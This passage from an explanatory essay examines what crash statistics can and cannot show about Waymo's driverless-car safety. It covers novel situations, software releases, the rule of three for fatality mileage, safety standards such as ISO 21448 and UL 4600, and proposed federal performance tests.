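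Both comparisons use an average that includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a measure of how people actually drive, but add that having fewer crashes than people does not by itself make a driverless car safe. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that many human drivers have old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. If that holds up, the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't independent.

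### How a car can crash less and still handle novelty badly

Most crashes happen in ordinary driving, so a car can crash far less often than human drivers do and still be bad at handling novel situations. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, cites US figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes and distraction in 10 per cent. A driving system avoids many such crashes because it doesn't drink or look at a phone.

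Suppose that drivers meet 100 novel situations per million miles, and that people crash in 0.1 per cent of them and a driverless car in 0.5 per cent. These numbers are invented.

| Crashes per million miles | Ordinary driving | Novel situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 3.90 | 0.10 | 4.00 |
| Driverless car | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.28 |

A driverless car could have 68 per cent fewer crashes than people overall, as in the IIHS study, and still crash five times as often as they do in novel situations. For example, if people have 3.9 crashes in ordinary driving and 0.1 in novel situations over a given distance, a car with 0.78 ordinary crashes (80 per cent fewer) and 0.5 novel ones would fit that description. A car with 1.25 ordinary crashes and 0.03 novel ones would have the same total but handle novel situations better than people. An engineer therefore can't tell from the total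 alone how well a car copes with the unexpected.

A low crash rate does limit how badly the car can handle novel situations. Even if all 1.28 crashes came from novel situations, the car would have crashed in only 1.28 per cent of the hundred it met. Waymo's argument is therefore sound for surprises that come up often. A low crash rate is good evidence that its cars can handle the examples it gives, a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car and another driver running a red light, which it says happen regularly at the scale of its fleet.

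The argument fails for rarer events. If a situation arises once in ten million miles, a car that crashed every time would raise its crash rate by only 0.1 per million miles, which is well within the margin of error of the IIHS result.

A crash rate also omits failures that cause no collision. Streetsblog gives the examples of cars that block emergency responders or pass stopped school buses. Waymo reported no collisions in the incidents behind its school-bus recall or when its cars entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn, so those failures did not change its crash figures. According to Infobae, Koopman has argued that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such cases.

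### A crash rate is also a projection

A crash rate describes miles that cars have already driven. Anyone who uses it to predict next year's crashes has to assume that the roads, the software and the traffic will stay much the same. Hume pointed out that we make the same kind of assumption when we expect bread to nourish us because it has done so before.

The software changes often, but Waymo calculates its headline rates from all its driverless miles, whichever release the cars were running. It correctly says that splitting up the miles would weaken the statistics, but pooling them can hide a bad release. Waymo says its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, there would be about five in the first week instead of about three, which could easily be chance. The pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. After a month,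 anyone who examined the new release separately would probably notice the increase. But crashes with serious injuries happen only about once in 90 million miles, so a doubling of those could go unnoticed for a year.

Waymo replies that the record supports its process for approving software, not just the software that produced the record. It reviews each release before putting it on the road, and says that good results afterwards build confidence that the same process will work in new places. Teoh and Kidd found in 2017 that the cars in Google's programme had a crash rate 64 per cent lower than human drivers. Waymo's own researchers put the reduction at 55 per cent in 2024, and the IIHS now puts it at 68. The advantage persisted even though the software changed a great deal over those years, which gives Waymo's argument some support. But the process that kept crashes low also approved the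 release that sent cars past stopped school buses, so a good crash record is weak evidence that a release has no new faults of other kinds.

The prediction is even weaker for new kinds of road. The IIHS comparison provides no evidence about freeways, where traffic is much faster around a car that stops in its lane or misreads a row of cones. California's freeway ban in November 2026 was consistent with every crash figure that Waymo and the IIHS had published, because Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles of good results came from other roads.

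Waymo plans several more changes of this kind. In July 2026 it was preparing to remove the human specialists from its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun testing its system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. It has since announced a service in Singapore, and it plans others in London and Munich. The five cities in its crash figures get little or no snow, so those figures aren't evidence of how its cars would handle a winter in Denver. Traffic in London and Singapore drives on the left. Local testing can narrow these gaps, and a company may have good reasons to expect success in each new place, but those reasons can't come from the crash rate in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues say that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

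Human driving also changes. Kalra and Paddock point out that US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles. A driverless car that is safer than today's human drivers may not be safer than human drivers ten years from now.

### How many miles would settle the question for deaths?

People care most about deaths, which are so rare that even a very large fleet provides little evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive to provide enough.

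Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death. If its true rate is $\lambda$ deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is close to $e^{-\lambda n}$. To rule out a rate with 95 per cent confidence, the fleet has to drive so far that a clean record would have no more than a 5 per cent chance at that rate:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

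After $n$ trials with no failures, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. They call this the rule of three, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. The death rate for human drivers is 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower.

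That is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive for researchers to estimate its death rate to within 20 per cent, and how far for them to show that the rate was 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers. They chose the second distance so that a test would detect the improvement four times out of five. The third column below shows how long each distance would take at 4 million miles a week.

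| What the fleet has to show (95% confidence) | Miles needed for deaths | Time at 4 million miles a week | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 16 months | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 42 years | 125 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | over 50 years | 161 million |

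In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test driving them before release. Waymo has since driven about that distance, mostly while carrying the public. It was 3.7 million miles short at the end of June 2026, so it probably passed the mark in early July. At the same pace, it would have reached about 360 million by the end of November. The last column also shows why Waymo's injury figures are much more reliable than any claim about deaths.

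Passing 275 million miles does not prove the point about deaths, because the record isn't clean. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of blame, so the comparison has to include this one. With one death, the condition becomes

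$$e^{-\lambda n}(1+\lambda n)=0.05$$

which gives $\lambda n\approx4.74$ and a distance of about 435 million miles. Waymo would reach that in the spring of 2027 if no one else died in a crash involving its cars. Those reports cover only one year, so the full count may already be higher. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

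The figure of 1.09 covers all US roads, while Waymo's miles come from city streets. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. That rate counts vehicles rather than deaths, but it suggests that Waymo's streets may be more dangerous than the average American road, in which case fewer miles would be enough. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to 2024, but this proves little, because human drivers would have had an average of 1.1 over the same 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of none.

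### Counting encounters instead of miles

The rule of three works for any repeated trial, so engineers can apply it to one kind of situation at a time. Suppose that once in every million miles, an officer stops a car and then disappears from its view. The fleet would meet this situation about 271 times in 271 million miles. If the cars waited correctly every time, engineers could infer a failure rate below 3/271, or about 1.1 per cent.

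Over the same distance, a car would encounter an event that occurs once in 90 million miles about three times. The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, but by an exact calculation, three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. The mileage provides no evidence about how the car would handle an event that has never occurred, although a Good–Turing estimate can suggest how often such events will turn up.

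The same reasoning applies to a new type of road. After a million freeway miles with no injury crash, a company could claim only that its injury crash rate on freeways was below three per million miles. That limit is twice the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found on ordinary streets.

These calculations treat the encounters as independent trials, but Waymo's cars run the same software and tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred passes through one junction therefore provide much less evidence than passes through a hundred different junctions.

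### What safety standards ask for instead

Since mileage can't settle the matter, engineers have written standards that ask for other kinds of evidence. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with a car that is dangerous although nothing in it has broken. A camera may work exactly as its makers intended and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

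| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | An ordinary green light | A strange sight that the car happens to handle well |
| Hazardous | A mattress in the lane, once engineers have listed it | An officer hidden by a truck, if nobody has thought of it |

Under ISO 21448, developers should identify the conditions that trigger known hazards, change the design or narrow the operational design domain, and test whether the change worked. They should also search for unknown hazards, for example with randomised simulations and long drives on varied roads. They have to set criteria for acceptable risk, argue that the remaining risk meets them, and keep monitoring the cars once they are in service. Distance driven still matters, but mainly because it helps developers find hazards they didn't know about.

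This is a sensible response to the weak claim, that nobody can tell in advance where a car will fail, because it makes the search for failures part of the engineering. But the developer can't measure the hazards that remain unknown. A search that finds nothing new may mean that few remain, or that everyone has been looking in the same places.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Koopman led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common oversights, and developers have to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then checks the argument. The standard sets no minimum mileage and no fixed road test.

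A safety case might include the claim that the car obeys an officer's stop signal until the officer releases it. The evidence could be tests in which trucks, buses and rain hide the officer for different lengths of time. UL 4600 also calls for developers to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in service. If a car drove off before the officer released it but hit nothing, that would count against the claim without raising the crash rate.

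Waymo says it prepares its own safety case before it deploys its system. No list can ensure that the people who write a safety case think of everything that could go wrong, and an assessor who reads a persuasive argument may overlook the same things they did.

US law requires neither standard. According to Streetsblog, NHTSA warned in July 2026 that driverless vehicles were repeatedly getting in the way of police and other emergency workers, and later that month said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. A performance standard sets a result a vehicle must achieve, such as stopping within a certain distance, and leaves the design to the maker. Vehicles would therefore have to pass specified tests, however many miles the fleet had driven.

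Whether such tests show anything about novel situations depends on what they include. Streetsblog's article argues that makers should have to identify the conditions in which ordinary traffic rules conflict with emergency directions, temporary road layouts or the safety of people nearby, and show what the car does in each. It also calls for limits on what remote staff can authorise and a log of what they do. These proposals address real failures, but a maker can train a car for any test whose details it knows in advance. NHTSA could publish the kind of situation, such as an officer overriding a signal, and keep the exact layouts secret. A car that passed would then have applied something it had learned to a case its makers had not prepared for in detail.

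Regulators would still need crash rates to check whether cars that pass the tests do well on the road, and at present only one company's rates can be calculated properly. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, and to state whether anyone was supervising the car. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*, Waymo says it supports a standard reporting system for the whole industry, including airbag deployments and a common scale for injuries.
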